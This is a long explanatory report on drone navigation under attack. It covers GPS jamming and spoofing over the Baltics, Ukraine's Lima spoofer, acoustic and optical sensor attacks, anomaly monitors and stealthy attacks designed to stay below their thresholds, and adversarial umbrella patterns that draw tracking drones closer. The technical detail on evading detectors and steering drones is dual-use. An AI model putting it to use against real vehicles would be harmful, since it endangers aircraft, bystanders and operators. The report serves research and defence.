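Pilots in Lithuania reported GPS disruption 1,022 times in June 2025, up from 46 in June 2024, according to Euronews (2025). They filed only 302 reports between January and early March 2026, or about 135 a month, yet the regulator called the situation essentially unchanged in LRT's *GPS jamming incidents reported by pilots continue in Lithuania, regulator says* (2026). Winter traffic is lighter, and pilots may have stopped reporting disruption they now expect on every flight, so the number of reports is a poor measure of how much Russia transmits.

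Most airliners can navigate without satellite signals because they carry other equipment. Litreev expects the first effects at airports, where crews that lose satellite-guided landing can use radio beacons beside the runway instead. He considers this more of an inconvenience than a mortal danger. The risk is greater in bad weather and when controllers must handle many affected aircraft at once. Ships have fewer alternatives. Militarnyi reports that the cargo vessel Saturn lost GPS for about 24 hours between Gdańsk and southern Gotland, at a time when Denmark was recording more and longer disruptions than ever before.

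In June 2025 the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for air travel, judged Russia's actions inconsistent with the Chicago Convention, the agency's founding treaty. It based this finding on data from Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia, Poland, Finland and Sweden. In October ICAO's Assembly passed a resolution that condemned the jamming and spoofing from Russian territory and called on Russia to prevent any repetition. This account comes from the Lithuanian Ministry of Transport and Communications' *ICAO condemns Russia for GNSS interference, undermining global aviation safety* (2025), and Lithuania was one of the complainants. ICAO cannot force a member to switch off a transmitter, and the interference has continued.

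### Ukrainian drones over Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania

In March 2026, drones came down in all three Baltic states within about 48 hours while Ukraine was attacking Russian oil ports nearby. Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026) reports that one crashed in southeastern Lithuania, one exploded in southeastern Latvia, and one hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia, injuring nobody.

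Livingstone (2026), in *How Russia is turning Ukraine’s drones against NATO*, reports that a drone struck an oil depot in Latvia on 7 May and exploded. On 19 May a drone crossed from Russia into southeastern Estonia around noon, and a Romanian fighter jet shot it down at 12:14. The next day a drone alert closed Vilnius airport and sent members of parliament into shelters. *Ukrainian drone shot down by NATO jet over Estonia*, a Reuters report in Japan Today, says that the Finnish military found nothing after Helsinki airport closed for three hours on 15 May, and that a Latvian alert on 19 May also turned up no evidence of a drone.

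Officials could observe the radar tracks, explosions and wreckage, but they had to infer why the drones were there. The Estonian military said only that the 19 May incident took place amid heavy spoofing and jamming, while Ukraine's foreign ministry said that Russia "continues to redirect Ukrainian drones into the Baltics". Lithuania made a similar accusation the following week. Moscow says that Ukraine uses NATO airspace as cover for its attacks, which Ukraine and the Baltic states deny.

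At least four causes could put a Ukrainian drone in Estonia, and a recovered flight log could help to separate them:

| Cause | Satellite position in the log | Likely path |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | missing | slowly growing departure from the route |
| Spoofing | present, but different from the radar track | a sudden turn or a steady offset |
| Malfunction | usually present and correct | depends on the fault |
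| Planned route | present and correct | matches the stored route |

In public statements in May, officials who blamed spoofing cited interference in the area but no log. This evidence is reasonable but circumstantial. Latvia's deputy chief of joint staff was more careful in March, saying that the drone over his country had most likely strayed or encountered electronic warfare.

A rough calculation makes jamming alone a weaker explanation for Auvere. The power station is less than 50 kilometres from the port of Ust-Luga, which Ukraine was attacking that night. According to Lrytas' *Ukraina rado pigų būdą numušinėti Rusijos dronus* (2026), which is based on a Politico report, Russian long-range weapons drift about 2 kilometres for every 100 they fly without satellite navigation. At that rate, even a drone that flew 1,000 kilometres without it would be about 20 kilometres off course. Ukrainian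 drones may have worse sensors, though, and nobody has shown publicly that this one was heading for Ust-Luga.

If spoofing did divert the drone, the Kaliningrad antennas were probably not responsible. Auvere is more than 550 kilometres from the nearest part of the exclave, well beyond the antennas' range even against airliners. OKO.press' *Elektroniczne ataki z Królewca* cites analysts at the Polish institute PISM who say the region's interference comes mainly from Kaliningrad and the Leningrad region. The Leningrad region borders Estonia and contains the port of Ust-Luga, so transmitters protecting the port could reach a low drone nearby.

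It is harder to establish whether Russia meant the drones to cross the border. Kuliešius says that interference peaks during Ukrainian attacks, as it would if Russia were defending its ports. But a signal that places drones too far east will send them west, and Estonia is west of Ust-Luga. After March, Russia could at least foresee this. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that Russia aimed a drone at the Latvian oil depot, since that would have required tracking the drone and steering it all the way there.

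The incursions have continued into the autumn. On 15 September a drone violated Lithuanian airspace and was later destroyed. Early on 27 November another briefly entered Latvia while the governor of the Leningrad region was reporting more than 40 drones shot down. According to Fakti.bg's *Another Violation of NATO Airspace*, Latvia launched an interceptor drone and NATO sent fighters, but the Latvian forces did not say whose drone it was or where it took off. The timing, during a Ukrainian attack, fits the earlier pattern but does not establish what caused the incursion.

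### Lima, Pokrova and the Shahed-type drones

Ukraine uses the same method against Shahed-type drones, Iranian-designed one-way attack aircraft that Russia builds under the name Geran. In November 2023 Valerii Zaluzhnyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, described a national system called Pokrova that could jam satellite navigation or replace it with false signals along the front and over most of the country. The detailed public claims are about a different system, Lima, which the company Cascade Systems developed with a military unit called Night Watch and the army began using in July 2024.

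Lima is named after the false position it often transmits, the capital of Peru. For a drone with a sensible state estimator, this should work much like jamming. Peru is about 12,000 kilometres from Kyiv, so the reading is far from the filter's prediction and the filter rejects it, at least at first. Kyiv Post's *Kyiv Bets on Low-Cost EW 'Lima' to Spoof Russian Drones* quotes the Night Watch commander, call sign Alchemist, as telling Politico that the system also shifts coordinates "by several kilometers". A smaller offset like this is more dangerous because a filter is less certain of its own prediction after a spell of jamming and may accept it.

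The company has delivered more than 400 Lima units at about €58,000 each. It estimates that a large city needs 30 to 100 of them, which together would cost about as much as one Patriot PAC-3 interceptor missile. It claims that Lima disrupted 20,500 Shaheds in 18 months, and that it diverted more than 10,000 drones and over 30 cruise missiles in the first three months of 2026. If the two counts overlap and use the same method, nearly half of the 18-month total came in one quarter. Heavier Russian attacks could explain that, but so could a looser definition of "disrupted", which might include a drone that loses satellite signals for a few minutes and still reaches its target.

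All these numbers come from the maker and the unit that operates the system. The New York Times visited the operators but could not confirm them, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine's GPS spoofing weapon sends Russian drones toward Peru*. Outsiders can easily verify that Lima transmits, because phones, watches and taxi apps around Kyiv show their users in Peru. One app estimated a journey at 12,276 minutes. These errors show that the counterfeit signal reaches ordinary civilian receivers, which are much less protected than many Russian weapons.

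Ukraine's air force statistics don't show how many drones counterfeit signals stop. In April 2025 the air force reported 53 "lost" drones separately from those it had shot down, according to Eleftheros Typos' *Ουκρανία*. By December it was giving one figure for both. After an attack with 270 armed Shaheds and 196 decoys, it reported 417 shot down or suppressed, according to Trench Art's *Ukrainians Are Secretly Taking Control Of Russia's Shahed Drones* (2025). Even a separate count of lost drones would include breakdowns and decoys, whose makers save money on navigation. According to Mint's *The silent electronic battleground shaping the future of warfare*, Ukraine does not disclose how many losses it attributes to electronic warfare and how many to in-flight failure, and the two can be hard to tell apart.

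The same problem affects the unit's boldest claim, that 33 of 62 Kinzhal ballistic missiles broke up inside Lima's coverage. The unit's officers say that false positions made the missiles turn too sharply for their speed. Dylan Malyasov, a journalist quoted by EurAsian Times, says the footage shows a mechanical defect and that electronic warfare cannot break a missile apart. His objection is too broad, because a false position can in principle trigger a destructive turn, but footage of a break-up does not show that a false position caused it.

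Sources also disagree about what happens to a drone that Lima diverts. Alchemist says that the system can send weapons into open fields. In December 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Ukraine's president, said that electronic warfare can neither shoot drones down nor redirect them. He has warned that drones knocked off target over Kyiv now hit whatever is beneath them (Stanovych, 2026, *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen*). Beskrestnov's view fits the mechanics better, because a regional signal can spoil a drone's aim without giving the defender control over where it lands, and a diverted drone still carries its warhead. Ukrainian officers also admit that Lima sometimes interferes with their own drones.

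Jamming alone can sometimes steer a drone if the drone responds predictably to losing its signal. An officer near the Belarusian border told Laichter and Moroziuk (2026), in *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, that some drones turn back to the last place where they had a stable signal. His unit jams such a drone until it turns round, stops jamming until it comes forward again, and repeats this until the drone runs out of fuel. For a time, the unit also sent drones a false command to reconnect to their operators, after which they disconnected and fell.

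### Antennas that ignore chosen directions

The first protection against false signals from the ground is an antenna that filters them out, and Russia's Kometa is the best-known example. Like the multi-antenna receivers in the previous section, it has several elements and can distinguish signals by direction, but it also removes the unwanted ones. A processor adjusts and combines the elements' outputs so that signals from the transmitter's direction cancel out, while those from the satellites overhead still get through. This works against both jamming and spoofing and restores normal satellite navigation.

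In theory, such an antenna can cancel signals from one fewer direction than it has elements, so a single powerful transmitter is easier to block than a ring of them around a city. In late 2024 Ukrainian forces found Chinese-made antennas of this type in Russian weapons. Night Watch and Cascade responded with an improved version of their system, Lima Quant, and Russia then added more elements to its antennas, according to Fakti.bg's *Ukraine uses electronic warfare against Russian ballistic missiles*. By October 2026 some Shaheds had antennas with 32 elements, up from 16 in earlier ones, which would raise the theoretical limit from 15 directions to 31.

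The drone now depends on an expensive part and on encountering fewer transmitters than its antenna can handle. According to Lrytas' *Neidentifikuoti dangaus taikiniai* (2026), many of the drones that stray into neighbouring countries do so because of cheap electronics, especially in foam-and-plywood decoys such as the Gerbera.

### Inertial navigation

A drone that rejects satellite signals can continue on its gyroscopes and accelerometers, which no radio transmitter can imitate. These can guide it across a narrow belt of interference, but they drift too much for it to hit a building at the end of a long one. At a drift of 2 kilometres for every 100 flown, the error reaches 20 metres after one kilometre. Maksym Skoretskyi, who heads electronic warfare for Ukraine's ground forces, says a glide bomb's miss of 20 metres may be enough to leave the target intact.

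Inertial navigation also depends on the last position estimated before the switch. If a counterfeit signal has already shifted that estimate by 3 kilometres, the drone keeps that error, and inertial drift adds to it.

### Matching the ground to a stored map

Cameras can limit the drift. In visual odometry, software follows features on the ground from one frame to the next and calculates how far the drone has moved. NASA's helicopter Ingenuity navigated this way on Mars. Small errors still accumulate. CNews' *В России создали систему навигации БПЛА, не требующую спутниковых и радиосигналов* (2026) describes how the Russian company Ploshchad corrects them by comparing the terrain with a stored digital map. A successful match gives the drone a position reference that does not depend on satellite signals.

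Cruise missiles have used map-matching for decades, and much cheaper aircraft are now starting to use it. Beskrestnov says Russia has fitted map-matching to the Geran-4 and Geran-5 on a flight controller called Susanin, and that ordinary Google satellite pictures are good enough for basic navigation. UA.News' *Russia has equipped the Geran-4 and Geran-5 with electronic warfare-resistant navigation systems* reports his forecast that Russia will develop the technology further in 2027 for longer-range drones and cheap cruise missiles. Ukraine's strike drones have similar systems.

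Civilian operators also want drones that can navigate despite jamming and spoofing. The Russian drone maker Geoscan built a system for this because its survey flights kept running into both. At a competition in 2026, its Geoscan 201 took off, flew a set route and worked out its own position and height without corrections from an operator. The company is still working on night flights, for which it plans to add a thermal camera.

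Navigating by matching the ground to a stored picture creates new dependencies. Darkness, cloud and fog can hide the ground, and snow or long shadows can make it look unlike the picture. UNN's *How the Russians made their "Gerans" even more dangerous* describes the system on the Geran-5 as less accurate than satellite navigation and essentially a backup. Nobody has published its accuracy in cloud or over changed terrain. The drone also depends on an accurate map. Geoscan's software downloads map data automatically from available sources before each flight, so anyone able to alter those data could shift the drone's calculated position without transmitting a signal.

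### Visual guidance onto the target

Map-matching brings a drone to the right area, and onboard visual guidance, such as the software for the 50,000 Ukrainian Shrikes described earlier, can take over from there. Once the software has locked on, an error in the drone's coordinates no longer matters. The result then depends on whether the vision model recognises and tracks the right object, and cameras can also be deceived.

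Vito Tomasi, a managing director at the German drone maker Quantum Systems, thinks such software is not yet reliable enough to navigate long distances on its own. Long-range drones therefore combine methods. Ukrainian specialists who examined a Geran-5 found a Kometa antenna and an inertial system, and a newer version probably adds optical navigation, according to Channel 24's *"Герань-5" научилась летать без GPS*. To mislead such a drone for long, a spoofer must get its signal past the antenna and then keep the false position close enough to the inertial and camera readings.

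## False motion readings and the monitors built to catch them

A drone that rejects satellite signals as unreliable navigates by its gyroscopes and accelerometers. It also needs the gyroscopes to stay level. A false position takes a drone off its route over seconds or minutes, while a badly wrong gyroscope reading can tip it over almost at once. In 2015 Son, Shin and colleagues reported in *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors* that sound could produce such readings.

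### How sound crashed a drone

Small drones use gyroscopes whose moving parts are microscopic and sit inside a chip. A tiny mass vibrates steadily along one line. When the chip rotates, a sideways force acts on the mass:

*F* = 2*mv*Ω

Here *m* is the mass, *v* its speed and Ω the rate of rotation. The chip measures the sideways movement electrically and reports it as rotation. But the mass and its supports have a resonant frequency, at which even a weak push causes a large movement. Loud sound at that frequency shakes the mass sideways, so the chip reports rotation even when it is still.

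Son and colleagues tested 15 types of gyroscope from four makers by playing tones through an ordinary speaker 10 centimetres away. Seven types responded, some to audible tones and others to ultrasound. In the worst case, the readings of a motionless chip scattered 31 times as widely as in silence. Some of the other eight types may also be vulnerable, because the data sheets for five of them list resonant frequencies that the tests failed to find.

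The researchers then built two drones, each with one of the vulnerable gyroscope types, and fixed a speaker 10 centimetres above the gyroscope. The first drone lost control and fell in all 20 trials. Its flight controller used the raw readings unchecked and based part of each correction on the change between consecutive readings. The erratic readings therefore drove the motor commands between their minimum and maximum values, and the pilot's throttle had no effect. In the trial the researchers describe in detail, the drone recovered once the sound stopped.

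The second drone was unaffected because sound disturbed its gyroscope's readings only for rotation about the vertical axis, and its compass also measured its heading.

An attacker would rarely be able to mount a speaker on the target. Son and colleagues calculated that their speaker would work from no more than about 17 centimetres, but that a commercial long-range loudspeaker could work from about 37 metres. The calculation covers only the spreading of the sound and leaves out wind, absorption by the air and the difficulty of aiming at a moving drone, so the practical range is probably shorter.

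Putting paper, acrylic, aluminium or foam between the speaker and one gyroscope cut the disturbance on the three axes to 24, 16 and 60 percent of the original. In a simulation of the drone that crashed, the disturbance had to be at least 37 percent of full strength to swing all the motors through their whole range. Such a barrier would therefore have made the attack much harder, though it can also trap heat and interfere with other sensors.

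### From disturbing a sensor to controlling it

Erratic readings can crash a drone, but an attacker has to control the readings to steer it. In *WALNUT* (2017), Trippel, Weisse and colleagues looked for a way to make accelerometers output values the attacker chooses. The method depends on how a chip converts a continuous vibration into a series of numbers.

Suppose a chip takes 1,000 readings a second and sound shakes its mass exactly 5,000 times a second. The mass completes five whole swings between readings, so it is at the same point for every reading, and the chip reports a steady false acceleration. If the chip's clock runs slightly fast and it takes 1,000.1 readings a second, the mass is at a slightly different point for each reading, and the false acceleration reverses direction about once a second.

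The group deceived 15 accelerometer models, according to Medical Design Briefs' *Sonic Cyber Attack Shows Security Holes in Ubiquitous Sensors*. Tom's Hardware's *'Walnut' Attack Uses Sound To Trick Sensors* describes two demonstrations. In one, tones added to a music video made the output of a phone's accelerometer trace the word "WALNUT". In the other, sound disrupted the steering of a model car controlled by tilting a phone. Son's group had expected a phone's compact casing to protect its gyroscope. The WALNUT experiments tested accelerometers, not gyroscopes, but they suggest that a casing is not reliable protection.

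*Injected and Delivered* (Tu, Lin and colleagues, 2018) objects that WALNUT controlled exposed accelerometers wired to a hobbyist's circuit board, and that clock drift of the kind in the example limited the attack. Tu and colleagues developed methods that allow for the drift and used them on sensors inside complete devices. These methods gave an attacker more control, but not enough to steer a drone freely. Gao et al. (2022) point out that sound aimed at one axis also affects the others, so an attacker who wants to turn a drone may roll it over instead. They studied how the false signals spread across the axes to find out how much control an attacker could really have.

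These experiments are between four and eleven years old, and the sensors they used are older still. *Un-Rocking Drones* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2023) lists shielding and changes to circuits or the sampling rate as known remedies. All of these require new hardware, so makers can build them into new models but owners can't add them through a software update. The published tests don't establish how many drones on sale in 2026 have these remedies, and a test on one gyroscope is weak evidence about another. The evidence therefore doesn't justify assuming either that the problem has gone or that a loudspeaker would bring down a current drone.

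### Moving the ground under a camera

Many drones hold still near the ground by using a downward camera to measure optical flow, the movement of the picture as the drone drifts.

In 2016 Davidson and colleagues used light to deceive the downward-facing camera that a drone uses to detect drift. If a pattern of light on the ground moves north, the camera's image changes as it would if the drone were drifting south. The flight controller corrects by flying north, so the drone follows the pattern. Kim, Kara and colleagues write in *Insights on Using Deep Learning to Spoof Inertial Measurement Units* that this gave Davidson's team implicit control over the drone's route.

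An attacker steering a drone with a moving light pattern only has to move the light, because a drone that follows the pattern at the same speed sees no movement beneath it and stops correcting. In GPS spoofing, the attacker must keep adjusting the false position as the drone moves. But the light must dominate the camera's view, which is hard in sunshine, over strongly textured ground or from far away. Kim and colleagues also note that they did not test the attack against an industry-grade autopilot with its own anomaly detection. An autopilot with good satellite positions would soon detect that the camera and the receiver disagree.

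### Predicting motion from the motor commands

A drone cannot begin to spin quickly unless its motors or an outside force turns it. Software can therefore check a gyroscope by comparing its readings with how the drone should respond to its latest motor commands. Akowuah and Kong call the rule behind this check a physical invariant, a property that always holds because the system obeys physical laws.

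A normal state estimator makes its predictions from gyroscope and accelerometer readings, so a false reading corrupts the prediction used in its internal check. A prediction based on motor commands adds to that check because it comes from a separate source.

In 2018 Choi and colleagues presented such a monitor for drones and ground rovers in *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles*. The monitor describes the vehicle's motion with linear equations, in which each effect is proportional to its cause. For example, the position after a tenth of a second is the old position plus 0.1 times the speed. Such equations are quick to calculate but describe a manoeuvring quadcopter poorly, because the sideways push depends on the sines and cosines of its tilt, and turning about one axis affects the others.

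*SAVIOR* (Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues, 2020) uses the standard nonlinear equations of quadcopter flight. These are the same for every quadcopter except for a few numbers, such as mass, arm length and propeller thrust, which software can work out once for each drone from recorded flights.

During flight, the monitor calculates a residual, *r*, for each sensor. The residual is the reading minus the prediction, like the innovation in a Kalman filter. It is never exactly zero, because sensors are noisy and no model is perfect, so the monitor needs a rule for how much disagreement to tolerate.

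### Setting the threshold

A common rule is the chi-square test. For one sensor, it compares the square of the residual with its normal variance σ² and raises an alarm if

*r*² / σ² > *T*

where *T* is the threshold. A low threshold catches small attacks but raises frequent false alarms. Suppose that a gyroscope's residual has a normal spread (σ) of 1 degree a second, that the errors are independent and follow the bell curve, and that the monitor checks 50 times a second. An attacker adds a constant false rotation of 1 or 2 degrees a second.

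| Threshold *T* | Average time between false alarms | Average time to catch 2 degrees a second | Average time to catch 1 degree a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6 | 2 seconds | 0.07 seconds | 0.35 seconds |
| 16 | 5 minutes | 0.9 seconds | 15 seconds |
| 25 | 10 hours | 15 seconds | 10 minutes |

The lowest threshold has a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per check, which at 50 checks a second averages one false alarm every two seconds. The highest gives one false alarm in 10 hours, but it would let the smaller attack run for about half of a typical small drone's flight.

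The test is slow to catch small attacks because it judges each residual separately and forgets it. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds them up instead:

new *S* = max(0, *S* + |*r*| − *b*)

The monitor raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a threshold τ. The allowance *b* is slightly larger than the average residual in normal flight, so that *S* keeps falling back to zero. In the example, the average size of a normal residual is 0.8, *b* is 1.2 and τ is 8. A false rotation of 2 degrees a second increases the average residual to about 2.0, so *S* rises by about 0.8 at each check and passes 8 after about 10 checks, or 0.2 seconds, compared with 15 seconds for the chi-square test with the highest threshold. The monitor's false alarms would still be hours apart.

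The 2018 monitor also added up residuals, but it reset the sum to zero after a fixed time window, so a weak attack might not build up enough error to trigger an alarm. Quinonez and colleagues compared it with their own monitor, SAVIOR, on a drone. When catching nearly all the attacks, SAVIOR had a false-alarm rate below 2 percent, while the older monitor's rate was around 40 percent. Part of the gap may come from the settings the researchers chose for the older monitor, such as a three-second window, but SAVIOR's better model and sum without resets should both help.

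SAVIOR detected a GPS attack on the drone in 0.2 seconds and a false camera image on a model car in 0.1 seconds. It used about 5 percent of the processor's time on a real drone, so processing load is not much of an obstacle. In all these tests, the researchers inserted the false readings through software rather than with sound or radio. This tests the monitor well enough but doesn't show that an outside attacker could produce those readings.

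Wind is a bigger problem. The table assumes that errors are independent, but a gust pushes every residual in the same direction for as long as it lasts, so the cumulative sum grows as it would during an attack. In simulation, a sudden rise in wind made SAVIOR raise false alarms. Adding a wind sensor's readings to the model prevented them, but this requires more equipment and one more sensor to trust. There was no significant wind during the real drone's flights.

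### Attacks that stay below the threshold

An attacker who knows the model and the settings can calculate how much error the monitor allows. With the CUSUM in the example, he could make one reading wrong by 9.2 degrees a second, which brings *S* exactly to 8, and every later reading wrong by 1.2, which keeps it there without ever triggering the alarm.

Detection rates can't show how well a monitor limits such an attacker, because by definition it never detects him. Quinonez and colleagues instead ask how far he can push the vehicle while staying hidden. In one test, a stealthy attack altered the altitude reading for 20 seconds. With the 2018 monitor, the drone crashed without an alarm. With SAVIOR, which tolerates less error, the drone's height changed only slowly and recovered when the attack ended.

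Pattabiraman (2020) made a similar criticism of earlier sensor attacks, which all assumed that the vehicle had no protection. He asked whether an attacker could do harm while staying hidden from a monitor. In 2021, Dash and colleagues reported attacks that did both on eight vehicle systems. Success on eight systems, rather than a single drone, makes it less likely that the weakness lies in one badly tuned monitor.

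Some stealthy attacks do little lasting harm. Kim and colleagues tried to train a neural network to calculate false accelerometer and gyroscope readings that would divert a simulated drone without triggering an alarm. Some versions produced absurdly large numbers, and the network had to deliver a new value every 4 milliseconds, which was too fast for a small onboard computer like those hobbyists use. Even with a perfect network, the estimator would correct itself each time an honest reading arrived from the GPS receiver or the barometer, and the drone would return towards its route. The researchers expect that an attacker who controls only the inertial sensors can make a drone wobble around its route but cannot permanently divert it, unless the drone has lost its other position sources.

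### When the error can grow without limit

In *Stealthy Perception-based Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Khazraei, Meng and Pajic (2023) simulated a quadcopter running PX4 that followed a ground vehicle by watching a square marker on its roof and, in a second task, landed on the vehicle. The attacker could read and replace the camera images and the satellite and inertial readings, and had a good model of how the drone flies.

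They call an attack strictly stealthy if no possible monitor would raise the alarm more often during the attack than in normal flight, a stricter standard than staying below one monitor's threshold. To approach strict stealth, the false readings must describe a flight that a real drone could have made with the same motor commands.

The attacker starts with a very small error, such as a tilt of 0.01 radians (about half a degree) that the false readings conceal. Gravity and thrust then do the rest. A drone with that much extra tilt accelerates sideways at about 0.1 metres per second squared, so its distance from the correct position is roughly

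*d* = ½ × 0.1 × *t*²

which is 3 metres after 8 seconds and about 180 metres after a minute, if air resistance is ignored. At each step the attacker calculates how far the drone has slid, subtracts that movement from the position readings, and redraws the marker where the camera would have seen it without the slide. The estimator, the camera and the monitor all agree that the drone is directly above the vehicle.

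In the simulation, the drone moved up to 3 metres away from the vehicle it was following. The real vehicle then left the camera's view, and the researchers stopped the attack. In the landing task, the drone ended up 1 metre away. The researchers used two monitors, a chi-square test and a neural network, both set to a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Over 10 runs of each task, both also raised alarms about 1 percent of the time during the attack.

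The attack was easier to detect when the attacker rushed it. Starting with an error ten times as large raised the chi-square detection rate to 26 percent in the following task and 55 percent in the landing task, and the neural network detected the attack even more often. The attack was also easier to detect when the attacker falsified only the images, because the satellite and inertial readings still reflected the drone's real movement. In one task, a displacement of 0.4 metres raised the chi-square detection rate to 79 percent, and one of 0.6 metres raised it to 100 percent.

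These results and those of Kim's group make it fairly clear when an attacker can keep pushing a quadcopter off course. No physical force returns a drifting quadcopter to its route, so only its sensors can limit the error. If the attacker controls every sensor that would reveal the drift, and begins gently enough, the error can grow for as long as the attack lasts. If at least one accurate position reference is outside the attacker's control, the error can grow only until the quadcopter's estimated position differs from that reference by more than the monitor's threshold. The reference must not drift, so an uncompromised accelerometer would not be enough for long.

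SAVIOR accepts this limit. It excludes attackers who can falsify all the sensor and motor signals, and requires that at least one combination of these signals can still reveal the attack. Falsifying all of them together is far beyond what a loudspeaker, a laser or a GPS spoofer can do. It requires access to the data inside the vehicle or on its network, and an attacker with that much access may have easier ways of taking control.

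### Flying on after the alarm

When a prediction exposes a false sensor reading, the vehicle can use the prediction in place of the reading. Choi, Kate and colleagues (2020), in *Software-based Realtime Recovery from Sensor Attacks on Robotic Vehicles*, built a recovery system that does this and tested it on six vehicle systems, including a real quadcopter and rover. They report that it prevented crashes under attacks on several sensors and during different manoeuvres.

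How long this can last depends on which sensors remain. If only a gyroscope is under attack, satellite positions can still keep the drone on its route. Without any position source, the model's errors accumulate. If its predicted acceleration is wrong by 0.05 metres per second squared, the position would be wrong by 2.5 metres after 10 seconds, which may be accurate enough to land or to leave the range of a loudspeaker. After a minute, it would be wrong by 90 metres.

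Automatic recovery also makes false alarms more harmful. If a gust triggers the alarm, the recovery software may discard accurate readings and rely on a model that doesn't account for the wind, just when that model is least accurate. A designer who would accept a false alarm every hour on an operator's screen might not accept one that changes how the drone flies.

By the time the alarm sounds, false readings may already have corrupted the estimate from which the recovery starts. Two later systems from Dash and colleagues approach recovery differently. PID-Piper runs a second, learned controller beside the normal one and lets it take over during an attack. DeLorean tries to identify which sensors are under attack and replaces only their readings, using states it stored earlier. These states help only if the monitor detects the attack before bad states overwrite the good ones, so a slow attack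 is harder to undo as well as to detect.

Jeong and colleagues aim to recover the full, true readings of both gyroscopes and accelerometers after an acoustic attack, without new hardware. Earlier software could only partly restore a gyroscope's readings. If the method works reliably, the drone would not need to fly on predictions. But it addresses acoustic attacks, and would not help if an intruder replaced the readings after they left the chip.

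## A printed umbrella that draws tracking drones closer

Many consumer drones can follow a person without a pilot. The owner marks someone on the screen, and the drone follows them at a steady distance, which it estimates from the camera image. Police forces, border agencies and stalkers also use this function. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) showed that the person being followed can draw such a drone closer by opening an umbrella printed with an adversarial pattern. The group, from the University of California, Irvine, presented the work at a security conference in San Diego in February 2026.

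Earlier attacks on tracking software mostly made it lose its target, but the operator can then select the target again and continue. If a drone is drawn close enough to be caught in a net, the operator loses it permanently, and whoever catches it can examine its software and perhaps identify its pilot.

### How the size of a box sets the distance

When the owner marks a person, the software stores that part of the picture as a reference. In each later frame, a neural network called a single-object tracker looks for the best match, draws a box around it and gives the box a confidence score. The flight software turns the drone to keep the box in the middle of the frame, and flies forwards or backwards to keep it the same size. This works because a target's height in the picture depends on its distance:

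*p* = *f* × *s* / *d*

Here *p* is the height in pixels, *s* the real height, *d* the distance and *f* a constant of the camera. If *f* is 1,000, a person 1.7 metres tall is 170 pixels high at 10 metres and 340 at 5.

Suppose a drone is following this person at 10 metres, and a pattern makes the tracker report a box half the correct height. The reported height drops from 170 pixels to 85, as it would if the person had walked away to 20 metres, so the drone flies forwards. It stops at 5 metres, where the person is 340 pixels high and the tracker reports 170. As long as the tracker keeps reporting the same fraction of the true height, the final distance is the starting distance multiplied by that fraction.

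The person with the umbrella only has to point it at the drone, whereas a GPS spoofer has to watch the aircraft and keep adjusting the false position. The drone's own distance control then moves it closer to the umbrella.

### Earlier attacks on drone cameras

A white-box attacker adjusts an adversarial pattern step by step until the model makes the desired error. To make the printed pattern work outdoors, the attacker repeats this over many pictures with different backgrounds, angles and lighting.

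The first such patterns aimed at drones were meant to hide things. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020) laid patches over images of large military equipment and found that a patch covering a small part of an object could stop a detector from finding it. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) reports a 47 percent loss in the detector's performance. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021) tested printed patches placed on and around cars. These also worked, but how well depended on the light, the weather, the season and the distance to the camera.

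Unlike camouflage nets, these patches can themselves be easy to detect. Van Etten (2022), in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, made 24 patches to hide buses, cars, trucks and vans, and then tested how easily the patches could be detected. On average they were 24 percent easier to detect than the vehicles they were meant to hide. An army that covers its trucks with such patches may therefore make them easier to find for any opponent who has trained a detector to look for patches.

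Other researchers used patterns to steer the victim drone. *Flying Adversarial Patches* (Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues, 2023) proposed mounting a pattern on a second drone, which could hold it anywhere in the victim's view, and tested the idea on a public model and dataset. *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues, 2023) then tested it in flight. The victim was a very small drone that used a neural network to estimate a person's position and follow them. The attacking drone carried two printed patches, one on each side, and turned round to switch between them. Each patch, held at the right place in the victim's camera image, made the network report a person at a position the attacker had chosen, and the victim followed the patches instead of the person. The attack was white-box, and the attacking drone had to know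 the victim's position throughout.

Light can deceive a camera as well as print. Many better drones carry a stereo camera, which has two lenses side by side and measures distance from the shift of an object between the two pictures:

*z* = *f* × *b* / *x*

Here *z* is the distance, *b* the gap between the lenses and *x* the shift in pixels. With lenses 10 centimetres apart and an *f* of 800, an object 8 metres away shifts by 10 pixels, and an object 0.5 metres away shifts by 160. The software has to match the points in the two pictures that belong to the same object, and a wrong match gives a wrong distance.

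In *DoubleStar*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2021) shone two projectors at a stereo camera, and the software wrongly matched two separate glares, or their reflections inside the lenses, as one object. They needed no knowledge of the software and no access to the camera's pictures. The attack worked on a DJI Phantom 4 Pro V2 from up to 15 metres away at night and 8 metres by day, and made the drone detect nonexistent obstacles at distances between half a metre and 16 metres. The drone stopped suddenly or drifted away from them, and its pilot could not fly on because obstacle avoidance overrides the pilot's commands.

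### Two kinds of pattern

A pattern that shrinks the tracker's box by a fixed fraction can bring a drone within range of a net but will rarely make it crash. The tracker would have to report a box at 5 percent of its true height to pull a drone from 10 metres to half a metre. At 10 metres, that box would be less than 9 pixels high, which leaves the tracker very little to recognise.

Xie and colleagues made patterns of both kinds. Their simpler design against MixFormer, a recent tracker, looks like a small standing person. The tracker stays locked on to this figure, so the fraction hardly changes as the drone approaches. The progressive design consists of nested shapes. As the drone gets closer, its camera resolves finer detail and the tracker moves to a smaller part of the pattern, so the fraction keeps falling and the drone continues to approach.

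### Tests on video and with a carried drone

The researchers used a drone to film four people with umbrellas in several outdoor places, digitally added the patterns to the umbrellas in the footage, and ran four trackers on the result. For comparison, they used an umbrella with a photo of its owner on it, which requires no knowledge of neural networks.

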